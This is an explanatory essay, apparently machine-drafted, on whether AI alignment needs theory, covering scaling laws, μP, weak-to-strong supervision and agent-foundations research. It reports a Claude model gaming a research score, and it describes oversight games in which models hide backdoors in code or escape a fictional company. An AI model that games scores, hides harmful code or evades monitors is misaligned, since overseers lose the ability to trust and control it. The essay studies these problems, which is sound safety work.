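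Kosoy is right about resonance, but a proof of that kind would not have covered the flutter that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, because the wind's force depended on the deck's motion. Shah's example is therefore historically doubtful, but his point about assumptions still holds. Kosoy had already said that the assumptions need support from outside the proof.

Shah used another example to argue that a quick, imperfect method can be better than a perfect one that may come too late. Somebody has to say whether 21 coin flips will produce more heads or more tails. Machine A is easy to build and reports each flip with a 1% chance of error. Machine B makes no errors, but there is only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. Shah judged A much the better plan, and the arithmetic supports him. The final answer is right about 97% of the time with A, because one misread flip rarely changes the majority,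 and 75% of the time with B, counting a blind guess if the machine isn't ready.

He did not intend the coins as a full model of alignment, and they leave out the hardest part. The 97% depends on the errors being independent and on the 1% error rate still holding in the real setting. If machine A had always worked in the laboratory but read every flip backwards in the real setting, its answer would be wrong about 97% of the time. Anyone relying on the 97% therefore needs a reason to think the error rate will carry over, and the first premise requires such a reason.

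### Sandwiches, code and AI

In her essay, Kosoy gives three differences between making sandwiches and dealing with the risks of AI. Making a sandwich resembles tasks that people's ancestors faced, so human intuition suits it. It also depends on human tastes, which people know from their own experience, whereas the question of what kinds of intelligent agents are possible has little to do with those tastes. And cooks can keep trying however many bad sandwiches they make. She thinks that easy trial and error also explains how deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, succeeded with only modest use of theory. In her view, mathematics helps people learn from limited data, so it matters most when experiments are scarce or dangerous.

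The last difference is the most important for Shah's example of programming. Programmers write code for new problems all the time, but they also run it and fix it when it doesn't work, so some of their apparent success at extrapolation comes from correcting mistakes afterwards. They also write in languages whose designers specified what each instruction does. Kosoy said that she could turn her own informal reasoning about simple code into a proof if she wanted to. Nobody can do that with informal reasoning about a trained network.

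Shah also raised an objection that is harder to answer. The case that AI is dangerous is itself an informal extrapolation with no mathematical theory behind it, so Shah asked why we should trust it but not informal reasoning about how to make AI safe. Kosoy granted that the arguments about risk are only evidence and that most of the big questions are far from settled. But it takes less evidence to show that a bridge might fall than to show that it won't, so an informal argument can be a good reason to worry about an AI system without being good enough to justify launching it.

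A mathematician who commented on the essay wanted advanced mathematics to be necessary for alignment but was not convinced that it is. The commenter also said that mathematical research relies on fuzzy intuition far more than Kosoy had suggested. Kosoy replied that people can still agree much more easily on whether a proof is valid than on whether an informal argument is. This would help regulators tell real solutions from fake ones, but only if they can also judge a proof's assumptions.

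### Which kind of theory the argument needs

Kosoy's sentence about extrapolation is close to true if "theory" includes any account of causes, but false if it means theorems. Griffith had good reason to expect efficient turbine blades, and Froude to expect a certain resistance at full size, and both relied on approximate models and measurements. Shah's programming doesn't contradict the sentence in the wider sense of "theory", because he knows what his instructions do. His objections therefore count against demanding proofs. To show that alignment doesn't need theory in the wider sense, he would have to show that people can extrapolate with no account of causes, and he didn't claim that.

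Shah's own position depends on informal understanding and experiments being enough for superhuman AI. That is possible, but success with ordinary software is weak evidence for it, because people have much less informal understanding of trained networks than of ordinary software.

Kosoy's position needs theorems whose assumptions people can check. *Why Theorems*, an online defence of this approach, describes the useful form as "if X, then this system is safe". If the theorem is correct, the system is at least as likely to be safe as X is to be true, so the theorem helps when people have better grounds for believing X than they had for trusting the system. X need not be proven. A commenter would be comfortable turning on an AI that was safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has proved this conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but computers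 have checked it for enormous ranges of numbers. The commenter also thought that nobody yet knows which theorems to prove, and that stating the right one is probably harder than proving it.

Yudkowsky and Soares need a theory between these positions, one that lets researchers predict in some detail what an AI would do with options it has never had. Approximate models served a similar purpose for jet engines and supersonic wings. Kosoy and Soares agree that nobody has such a model of how trained networks think.

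The fourth premise also leaves out protections that don't depend on predicting the AI correctly. The Shuttle's engineers were wrong about how far the body flap would need to move, but it could move much further than they had expected to need. AI developers would struggle to build in a similar margin, because they have no agreed measure of how close an AI is to turning against them. Limiting what the AI can do may be more practical, and would protect people much as distance did from the blast at Bikini. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who criticises a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, has a plan for using AI labour safely that involves controlling the systems' options as well as their motivations. But such limits would have to hold against a system that may be better at finding gaps in them than the people who set them.

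## What small AI models can tell about larger ones

AI developers often use small models to predict how a much larger one will turn out, because the largest training runs cost too much to repeat with different settings. Some of these predictions have been very accurate, but most of the accurate ones concern how well a model predicts text or how to set up its training. Small models are a less reliable guide to a larger model's abilities, and researchers have only begun to test what small models show about alignment.

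### Scaling laws as fitted rules

A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text. For each word of a test text, developers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word before seeing it, and then they average the results. At a loss of 2.3, the model typically gives the right word a probability of about 10%, and at 1.8, about 17%.

An *AI scaling law* is a formula fitted to trained models that relates a measure such as loss to compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training), data or model size. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives this one for compute *C*, with a constant *C*₀:

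*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.054.

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.054, or about 0.88. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys other studies and finds an exponent of about 0.05 in nearly all those that fitted a power law of this form.

The formula implies that enough compute would bring the loss close to zero. This is impossible, because several different words could often come next. Many developers therefore add a floor *c*, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute:

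*L* = *aC*^−*b* + *c*.

Suppose a developer has trained three small models and wants to predict the loss of one with 10,000 times the compute of the largest. The losses in this example are invented. The formula with a floor is 2*C*^−0.1 + 1.5, where *C* is compute and 1.5 is the floor.

| Compute | Measured loss | Fit with a floor | Fit without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.47 |
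| 100 | 2.76 | 2.76 | 2.81 |
| 10,000 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 100,000,000 | not yet trained | 1.82 | 1.49 |

Both formulas match the small models to within 2%, but their predictions for the large one differ by 0.33. If the floor is 1.5, the formula without a floor predicts a loss that no amount of compute could reach.

Scaling laws are empirical, as Boyle's law was before physicists derived it from the motion of molecules. Simon and colleagues report that nobody can robustly predict the laws' exponents in realistic settings from the data and the network's design. Some researchers attribute the exponents to patterns in the data, while others think the architecture and the learning rule matter too.

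### How well the forecasts have held up

The best-known forecast is for OpenAI's language model GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a formula with a floor on the loss to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, OpenAI used the formula to predict the model's final loss on some of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI reported that the prediction was highly accurate but did not publish the fitted numbers.

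More recent forecasts have often been accurate too. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to networks for particle physics and predicted the loss of five later models to within 0.66%. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted the loss of language models with up to 7 billion parameters on new mixtures of data, with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a harder test, in which a law fitted to models with 14 and 30 million parameters was used to predict the loss of models with up to 600 million, some of which repeated their training data many more times. The typical error was about 8%, compared with 5% on the models used in the fit. The paper describes this as clean transfer, but with an exponent of 0.054, a developer would need more than four times the compute to lower the loss by 8%.

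In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), leaving the floor out of a formula made its predicted loss 0.50 too low for a model with 12 billion parameters, so the formula overstated the typical probability of the right word by a factor of about 1.65. Adding a third fitted number cut the error on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, from about 22% to 6% for one set of models and to 10% for another.

A rule for dividing compute between model size and data also changed within two years. In the 2020 paper, the best model size grew with compute as *C*^0.71. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues concluded, in a study known as Chinchilla, that size and data should grow in equal proportion. For 1,000 times the compute, the older rule gives a model 135 times larger with about 7 times the data, and the newer one gives about 32 times as much of each.

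Researchers still choose between formulas mainly by which predicts best. On larger runs from the Chinchilla study, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* found an average error of 1.34% for a power law and 0.79% for a curve with extra terms. *Skaling* (2026) compares rival formulas on models with up to 25 billion parameters. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that the fitted numbers also depend on which runs a researcher includes and on the range of compute.

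Even with the right formula, a small error in the exponent causes a larger error in the forecast the further it extends. An error of 0.005 changes a forecast without a floor by 1.2% at ten times the compute and by 4.7% at 10,000 times. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that a change in the data or the training method can alter the curve itself. A margin of error calculated from the small runs doesn't account for such a change.

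Occasionally, fitted formulas can be used to show that they must fail somewhere beyond the tested range. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) has one formula for loss as a function of compute and another for loss as a function of data. Its rule for dividing compute between model size and training data increases the data only slowly, so far beyond the tested sizes, the first formula predicts a lower loss than the second allows for that much data. At least one of the formulas must break down before that point, but the point depends so strongly on the exact exponents that it could not be located precisely.

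### Loss and particular abilities

Most people care more about what a model can do than about its loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined data on how performance on particular tasks changes with loss. A simple linear trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and small changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists abilities that appear suddenly, decline with scale, or follow a U-shaped curve.

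Arithmetic alone can produce a sudden jump in a model's score. If a problem takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins the answer, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 1% of such problems. At 90% it solves 12%, and at 99% it solves 82%. Scoring each step separately would show steady progress, but according to the review, better measures remove only some of the irregularity.

More encouragingly, the review also reports that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and architecture, as long as they were trained on the same data. This helps a developer who keeps the data fixed, but new generations of models are often trained on new data.

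The effects of fine-tuning, the further training that follows text prediction, can also depend on a model's size. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compares four models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, all trained on the same worked mathematics problems. The larger models learned ways of reasoning that helped on other tasks, while the smaller ones tended to copy the style of the solutions. Someone who tested only the smallest might have concluded that the training doesn't generalise.

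Other behaviour changes less. *CritICL* (2026) compares the kinds of mistakes two models from the same family make, one 48 times the size of the other. The models shared seven of their ten most common kinds of mistake, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.79. Neither result came with a theory that predicts which behaviour carries over to larger models.

### μP: rescaling the training settings

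Developers must also choose training settings such as the *learning rate*, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. Training is slow if the rate is too low and unstable if it is too high. The best value for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. *Maximal update parametrisation* (μP) is a set of rules for adjusting such settings to a network's width, the number of units in each layer. Theorists derived these rules by analysing how signals add up inside a network.

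Each unit multiplies each signal from the *n* units in the previous layer by a parameter called a weight, then adds up the results. The weights start out random, so the weighted signals partly cancel and their total grows only as √*n*. Making the starting weights proportional to 1/√*n* keeps the total about the same size at every width.

A training step, by contrast, changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the *n* changes mostly add up instead of cancelling, and the total shifts in proportion to *n*. Under Adam, a widely used learning rule, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step. The learning rate for these weights must therefore be proportional to 1/*n* to keep the shift the same at every width.

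If the best learning rate for a network 256 units wide is 0.004, a network 8,192 units wide, or 32 times wider, needs a rate of 0.004/32, which is 0.000125. At 0.004, each training step would change the wider network's signals about 32 times too much. The first and last layers follow different rules. μP makes the last layer's weights smaller than the older rule does, so the inner layers have to change more during training.

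Simon and colleagues explain that as networks become infinitely wide, each workable set of rules either leaves the signals inside the network almost unchanged during training or lets them adapt to the data. Most tasks need the signals to adapt, so theorists chose μP, which allows this.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) extended the rules to Adam and tested them on language models, machine translation and image classification. Settings tuned only on a small model were close to the best for a large one. In one experiment, the best learning rate under the standard rules fell as the network grew wider, but under μP it stayed nearly constant.

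This resembles scale-model testing, where an experimenter keeps the governing ratios the same for the model and the full-size object. Froude towed his models at a lower speed so that they would make the same wave pattern as the ship, and a developer using μP changes the learning rate so that each step has the same effect on the signals in a large network as in a small one. Neither method requires solving the full equations. Simon and colleagues make a similar comparison with engineers' use of the Reynolds number.

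The comparison has limits. The theory describes infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths. Theorists also have two rival rules for depth, the number of layers. These lead to different trained networks, and it is not yet clear which matters more. Finally, μP provides only the equivalent of the correct towing speed, because it shows how to train the large model but not what that model will learn.

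### Simon and colleagues' case for a theory

Simon and colleagues published their argument that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging in April 2026. They offer five kinds of evidence:

- Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. Networks that use only linear operations, for example, learn the strongest patterns in the data first, and real networks often learn simpler functions first too.
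- Very wide or deep networks can be easier to describe than ordinary ones, much as a gas is easier to describe than a handful of molecules.
- Simple formulas describe some overall measurements, including loss.
- Theorists have worked out what several training settings do, as with μP.
- Different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

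One of the simple formulas concerns *sharpness*, which measures how strongly the loss curves as the parameters change. In a simple valley with sharpness *h*, a step with learning rate *η* multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − *ηh*. If *h* is greater than 2/*η*, each step overshoots by more than the last. For a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. In experiments that used all the training data at every step, the sharpness of several kinds of network rose to about 2/*η* and then stayed near that value. Theorists have since explained that it stops rising because the overshooting moves the network towards flatter regions.

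Some sceptics object that decades of work have not produced a theory. Simon and colleagues reply that modern networks give researchers far more to measure, that many more people now work on the problem, and that other sciences also took decades. Other sceptics think language models are too complicated, and Simon and colleagues answer that theories of small parts, such as μP, are already useful. They expect people to remain involved even if AI speeds up the research. They also argue that safety will require some human oversight of AI, and that a theory people can understand would help them provide it.

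These are good reasons to keep working on a theory, but they don't show how soon we will have one. Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little part in daily practice. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language models, likewise calls the theoretical understanding of these models "disproportionately nascent".

A further difficulty for alignment is that Simon and colleagues want to predict averages over many examples, which can hide rare failures. If a model behaves disastrously in one conversation out of a million, its average score hardly changes. Simon and colleagues also distinguish a physics, a biology and a psychology of deep learning. Their theory is the physics, and they place a model's goals in the psychology, which they describe as the level furthest from it. Success would give alignment researchers better foundations, but would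 not by itself let them predict what a model will try to do.

### Weak models as stand-ins for human supervisors

People who train a superhuman AI will be supervising something more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imitated this situation at OpenAI by letting a weak model supervise a strong one:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included.
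2. They fine-tuned a stronger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the stronger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the student had achieved:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (strong model with correct answers − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the strong model. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their training compute differed by a factor of up to 10 million.

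| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even across the widest gaps; often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding students for confidence in their own answers (from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap) |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors; over 40% for some small gaps | Going through two models of intermediate size |
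| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%; almost never over 20% | First training the student on the conversations without the ratings (roughly 10 to 20 points more) |

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, which is encouraging because students that simply copied their supervisors would have done no better. But the task closest to how companies align their models, predicting people's preferences, gave the worst results. No method worked on all three tasks. Using intermediate models is a form of *bootstrapping*, in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. It helped in chess, made only a small difference on the language tasks, and did not improve preference prediction.

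Later theoretical work explains parts of this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend mainly on the quality of the supervisor and on what the training rewards. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses how weak labels can bring out knowledge the student already has, but does not cover transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Another risk, described in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), is that a misaligned supervisor can produce a misaligned student.

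In 2026 the AI company Anthropic had its model, Claude, look for better ways for a smaller model to supervise a larger one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap between a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Several copies of Claude then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes raised its score in unintended ways. The method had worked on small models and the test Claude was trying to beat, but The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement disappeared in Anthropic's production systems.

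*Automated alignment researchers* (August 2026) reports a more positive result. AI agents searched for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, and the best method remained effective on a model 4.5 times larger. This is direct evidence that an alignment method can carry over to a larger model, though the gap in scale was much smaller than in the forecast for GPT-4.

### What the supervision experiment leaves unmatched

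A weak-to-strong experiment used as a scale model has to match more than the gap in ability or compute between supervisor and student. That gap is the obvious quantity to match, but similar gaps gave very different results on the three tasks.

How easily the student can imitate the supervisor's mistakes also matters. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied those mistakes less, even though the training rewarded copying. This may not hold for a superhuman AI trained on human writing. Their students had never learned to predict what a small model would output, but such an AI would probably be very good at predicting human mistakes, so it might give the answers its supervisors expect even when it could give better ones.

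The students had also seen people do many of the tasks well, because their original training data came from people. Nobody can supply examples of superhuman work. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that both differences may make their results look too good. They partly checked the second difference by having an old image classifier supervise a newer network that had learned from unlabeled pictures, and the student still did much better than its supervisor. The experiments also gave the students no reason to deceive anyone, so they did not test one of the main worries about superhuman AI.

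### Scaling laws for oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did include an opponent. They set up games between a "Guard", the AI system doing the overseeing, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. Each model received separate ratings in the two roles, on the Elo scale familiar from chess. If the ratings are *G* and *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

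1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An opponent rated 400 points higher wins 10 games out of 11. The researchers measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They modeled skill at each game as a straight-line function of general ability, with flat sections where necessary.

They then calculated how likely oversight is to succeed against a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. They used the best number of bootstrapping steps, where in each step the current Guard oversees a slightly stronger system that then becomes the next Guard.

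| Game | Houdini's aim | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge of the side it has to defend | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Avoid being identified by the other players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge could be right half the time by guessing. The chances generally fall further as the gap widens.

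Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail. Suppose a Guard wins 99% of games against an equally capable Houdini, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. Against a Houdini 800 points more capable, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 82%, five steps 88% and twenty steps 78%. These figures assume that failures at different steps are independent, but Engels and colleagues warn that real steps may depend on one another.

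The games also simplify the problem in ways that could matter. The Houdinis misbehave because the researchers tell them to, and they only pretend to escape. Stronger models did better at Backdoor Code because more of their hidden functions worked, not because the working ones were harder to detect. The trend could change if a model learned to hide working functions better.

An Elo gap is at least a sensible candidate for a governing quantity, because each gap in skill corresponds to fixed odds of winning, whatever the players' absolute level. But the experiments controlled the gap in general ability, and skill in the two roles grows at different rates as general ability rises. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gain more from extra ability than Guards do. If a Houdini gained one point of skill for each point of general ability and a Guard only half a point, then making both 1,000 points more capable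 would widen the gap in skill by 500 points. The Guard's odds of winning would become about 18 times worse, although the gap in general ability had not changed. In debate, the judge's skill improved while the debaters' stayed constant, so the same change would favour the Guard. Engels and colleagues measured these rates on existing models and have no theory of what determines them, so they can't say whether the rates will stay the same for superhuman AI.

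## Theories proposed to carry alignment beyond testing

Nobody has a theory that predicts what a superhuman AI would do. Several research programmes aim to develop parts of such a theory, and they differ widely in what they would show about a system before its first real use.

### Definitions that hold under pressure

John Wentworth's essay *Why Agent Foundations?* starts from a deliberately simple plan in which people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI to pursue the good ones. One problem is that people will sometimes label bad outcomes as good, so the AI learns to produce whatever looks good to them. Another is that the AI may learn a goal that matches the labels only in the conditions where it was trained. Wentworth compares this to evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who use condoms.

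Both errors may be small at first. They grow because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when somebody optimises hard for it. Wentworth retells a story in which Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made, and got huge numbers of tiny, useless nails. When they rewarded weight instead, they got lumps of steel. The number of nails had been a reasonable guide to useful output as long as nobody was trying to maximise it. Wentworth notes that one can also see this as a failure to generalise, since optimisation pushes things into new conditions.

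Wentworth argues that some measures do not eventually fail like this, though many people conclude that all of them must. His counterexample is an electronic device that must not leak secrets by radio. If its designers only make sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, an adversary may still recover the secrets with more elaborate statistics. No adversary can learn anything from the radio signal if it has zero *mutual information* with the signals inside.

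A small example shows the difference. Suppose the internal signal *X* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the device leaks *Y* = *X*². Correlation measures only how well a straight line relates two quantities. The averages of *X* and of *XY* are both zero, so the correlation is zero too. But an adversary who sees *Y* = 0 knows that *X* is 0, and one who sees *Y* = 1 knows that it isn't. Mutual information measures how much uncertainty about *X* disappears once somebody knows *Y*. Because *X* fully determines *Y*, it equals the uncertainty in *Y* itself:

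(1/3) log₂ 3 + (2/3) log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.92 bits.

Identifying *X* completely takes 1.58 bits, so the device reveals more than half of the secret. The adversary's chance of guessing *X* rises from one third to two thirds. With zero mutual information, it would stay at one third, whatever the adversary calculated.

Wentworth calls a definition of this quality a "True Name". If researchers had one for "goal", they could inspect a trained system and see whether it had a goal its developers didn't intend, without waiting for it to act in new conditions. So far he has examples only from other fields, and he lists optimisation, goals, world models and abstraction among the concepts that still need such definitions. Even a perfect definition protects only what people apply it to. For example, a device that leaks no information through its radio signal may still leak it through its power consumption.

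Wentworth concedes that people sometimes succeed without the definition. Markets and reputations produced usable nails long before anyone had a robust mathematical account of markets, and the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key only once, seemed intuitively secure before anyone could prove it was. But he adds that people also got markets and encryption wrong repeatedly, often disastrously, because it is hard to tell which parts of a working arrangement are essential. His examples therefore fit the middle version of the claim about theory better than the strong one.

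### Kosoy's theory of agents

Kosoy is trying to build a general mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that model the world and plan towards goals. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) she compares its role to that of theory in cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure shows which assumptions people need to check, though it doesn't protect a user who chooses a birthday as a password. She wants a theory of agents to do the same for an untested AI. She also expects theory and experiment together to extrapolate well even where theory alone can't supply numbers, which is how Froude used them.

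She starts from AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives simpler descriptions more weight, updates on what it observes, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, and it has weaknesses that would matter even if one could.

Kosoy calls irreversible actions traps. The usual guarantees for systems that learn by trial and error limit their *regret*, the reward they lose because they had to learn. For example, button A might lead to permanent success and button B to permanent failure, or the reverse. A learner that doesn't know which is true can't guarantee low regret, because its first press permanently decides the outcome. Standard theorems avoid this problem by assuming that every action can be undone, so they don't cover the case of a first critical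 try.

Another weakness is that the real world is more complicated than any hypothesis the agent can hold, partly because the world contains the agent. Ordinary Bayesian learners assign probabilities to a set of hypotheses, and their guarantees assume that the truth is in the set. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example of what can happen when it isn't. A learner assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, but the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, and so on in runs that double in length. After 31 tosses the learner has seen 21 heads and puts the chance of another head at 67%, but the next 32 tosses are all tails. The learner makes the same mistake at the end of every run, so more data never corrects the error.

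Kosoy's remedy is *infra-Bayesianism*. The agent holds a set of probability distributions, which can leave parts of the world undescribed, and chooses the action whose worst expected result over the set is best. The same introduction illustrates this with a bet. A very good predictor asks one of two yes-or-no questions, and the player wins $1.10 for a correct answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, gives each answer a probability of one half and expects to gain 5 cents. But three times out of four, Bob would get at least one of the questions wrong, and the predictor then asks him one of those, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how the predictor chooses. Her worst expected result is a loss if she bets and zero if she doesn't, so she declines.

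Caution like Ingrid's can stop an agent from doing anything useful. If the agent allows for too many possibilities, for every action it will find one that ends in disaster, so somebody still has to choose the set of possibilities well.

Researchers have proved results for simplified versions of this problem. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which Kosoy co-wrote, bounds the regret of agents whose models assign a set of probability distributions to each decision. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements such agents in a finite setting. One would expect agents that plan for the worst case to do better in it, so the paper mainly shows that people can build them.

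Kosoy has also sketched how the theory might produce an aligned AI. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would:

1. Find all the agents in it.
2. Identify the user, for example as the agent with the closest loop of cause and effect to the AI when it was first switched on.
3. Infer the user's values from how the user would act.

It would then choose the plan that served those values best on average across the hypotheses. In 2023 she called this informal and said most of the work remained to be done. One conjecture, about whether an ideal agent's behaviour reveals what it values, turned out to be false as she had stated it, though she thinks other versions may be true.

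People often object that humans don't have consistent values for an AI to infer. Kosoy replies that the sun has no exactly defined centre of mass, but astronomers can still use the idea. She adds that asking whether an AI is aligned assumes that people have values to align it with. A more practical objection is that companies are building language models, which aren't derived from her theory. Her plan allows for a system only loosely based on the formal model, as long as its builders can argue convincingly that the differences don't matter. That argument would not be a theorem, and it too would have to hold beyond the tested range.

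### Can theorists do without experiments?

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair, who works on questions like Wentworth's and Kosoy's, writes that he finds it hard to think of an experiment that would help him. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and he doesn't think current models show the relevant behaviour. He believes researchers already have the information they need but haven't worked out what follows from it. He cites as a precedent Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936, apparently without doing experiments.

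A critic replying under the essay argues that this approach is likely to fail. Most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, the critic says, and people hear mainly about the exceptions. Computation may be one of the few intuitive ideas that happen to have a neat formal definition. The critic also points out that researchers can study people, who are somewhat agentic, and AI models, which are cheap to query. If a theory of agents explains nothing about either, it's unclear why anyone should trust its predictions about the first dangerous AI. Researchers also have to observe a real system to learn how far it behaves like an ideal agent.

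Another commenter defended Altair by listing ideas that began as pure thought, including Einstein's analysis of simultaneity. The commenter added that most experiments lead nowhere either. The critic answered that physicists kept Einstein's theory because it survived tests.

The critic has the stronger argument. Altair also cites the nuclear physicists, whose predictions for their first explosions were mostly right. But they had measured many reactions beforehand, and at Castle Bravo they badly misjudged a reaction whose contribution they had dismissed. Altair's reply that present models are too weak to show the behaviour he cares about has some force, but researchers can still test what a theory implies about weaker agents.

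### How data shape a network

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues study the kind of networks that companies already train, so this objection applies less to their work. They argue that most alignment methods, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or rewarding answers people like, work by changing the data a network learns from. The data shape the network's internal structure, and that structure determines what the network does in new conditions. If researchers understood both steps, they could predict from the training data whether a network would keep behaving as intended, and change the data if it wouldn't.

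The most precise part of their case comes from *singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. It describes how a Bayesian learner chooses between a simple solution that fits the data slightly worse and a complicated one that fits better. Let *d* be the difference in loss and *c* the difference in complexity, which depends on how precisely the parameters have to be set. After *n* examples, ignoring smaller terms,

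ln(odds in favour of the simple solution) = *c* ln *n* − *d n*.

The first term grows ever more slowly while the second grows at a constant rate, so the learner prefers the simple solution at first and the accurate one later. With *c* = 10 and *d* = 0.001, the preference switches at about 117,000 examples. The learner overwhelmingly prefers the simple solution at 50,000 examples and the accurate one at 200,000.

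Suppose the accurate solution is to follow a long list of human rules and exceptions, and the simple one is a shortcut that satisfies most of them. Even if the training data specified the right behaviour perfectly, the learner could still learn the shortcut because it had seen too few examples. A developer who could measure *c* and *d* would know roughly how much data was needed.

But developers don't train networks in this Bayesian way. They adjust the parameters step by step, which may not find the solution a Bayesian learner would prefer. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small networks first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complicated one, as the theory would suggest. In that case the simple solution worked on new problems and the complicated one had memorised the training data, so a preference for simplicity can help or harm.

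They also consider the view that experiment will be enough, since developers have come this far with almost no theory. They respond with the example of the steam engine, which tinkerers built before anyone understood thermodynamics. As engineers raised pressures and temperatures, people died in accidents, governments investigated, and better theory became necessary for safety. The example only partly supports their case, because everyone else survived those accidents and investigators learned from them.

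Other critics think that networks are too complicated to understand at the depth safety requires. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that this is quite plausible, but they point to recent success in finding recognisable concepts inside large language models, which shows that some understanding is possible. Another difficulty is that AI systems increasingly learn from the results of their own actions and so influence their own training data, which means a theory of how fixed data shape a network won't be enough.

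### What a thousand tests can establish

Standard learning theory already provides some guarantees about untested cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes learning theory in its Alignment Project and groups the open problems by where learning can fail, for instance when the inputs change.

Suppose a developer runs *N* independent tests and counts the failures. Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of the measured failure rate being wrong by more than *ε* is at most

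2 exp(−2*Nε*²).

For an error of 5 percentage points and 99% confidence, the developer needs *N* = ln(200)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 1,060 tests. If 2% of them fail, the true failure rate is very likely below 7%. This result holds regardless of how the system works or how capable it is.

It does assume that the tests and the later cases come from the same source. Testing a system on a thousand requests to fix computer programs, drawn at random from those users send, can establish its failure rate on such requests, but not on running a power grid. If a tenth of real requests are of a new kind, the system could fail on all of them, which raises the limit from 7% to about 16%. The assumption fails completely if the AI recognises tests.

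Rare disasters are hard to rule out by testing even when the source stays the same. To show with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million cases, a developer would need about 4.6 million tests without a failure.

### From unseen cases to unseen requirements

In *Alignment via Generalization*, the computer scientists Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) try to extend this kind of guarantee to alignment. Developers can't write down everything they want as one score. For example, scoring a self-driving car on how well it imitates human drivers would reward it for rolling through stop signs, as people do. The car could also raise its average score by improving on empty roads while getting worse at rare hazards.

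They therefore propose many separate requirements, each with its own scoring method, source of examples and passing threshold. Once the system meets a requirement, doing even better on it doesn't improve its result, so good ordinary driving can't make up for hitting pedestrians. The developer trains the system on some requirements and holds out others. If the system also meets the held-out ones, it has probably learned something closer to the intention behind the requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this *Aligned-PAC learning*, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of guarantees like the one above.

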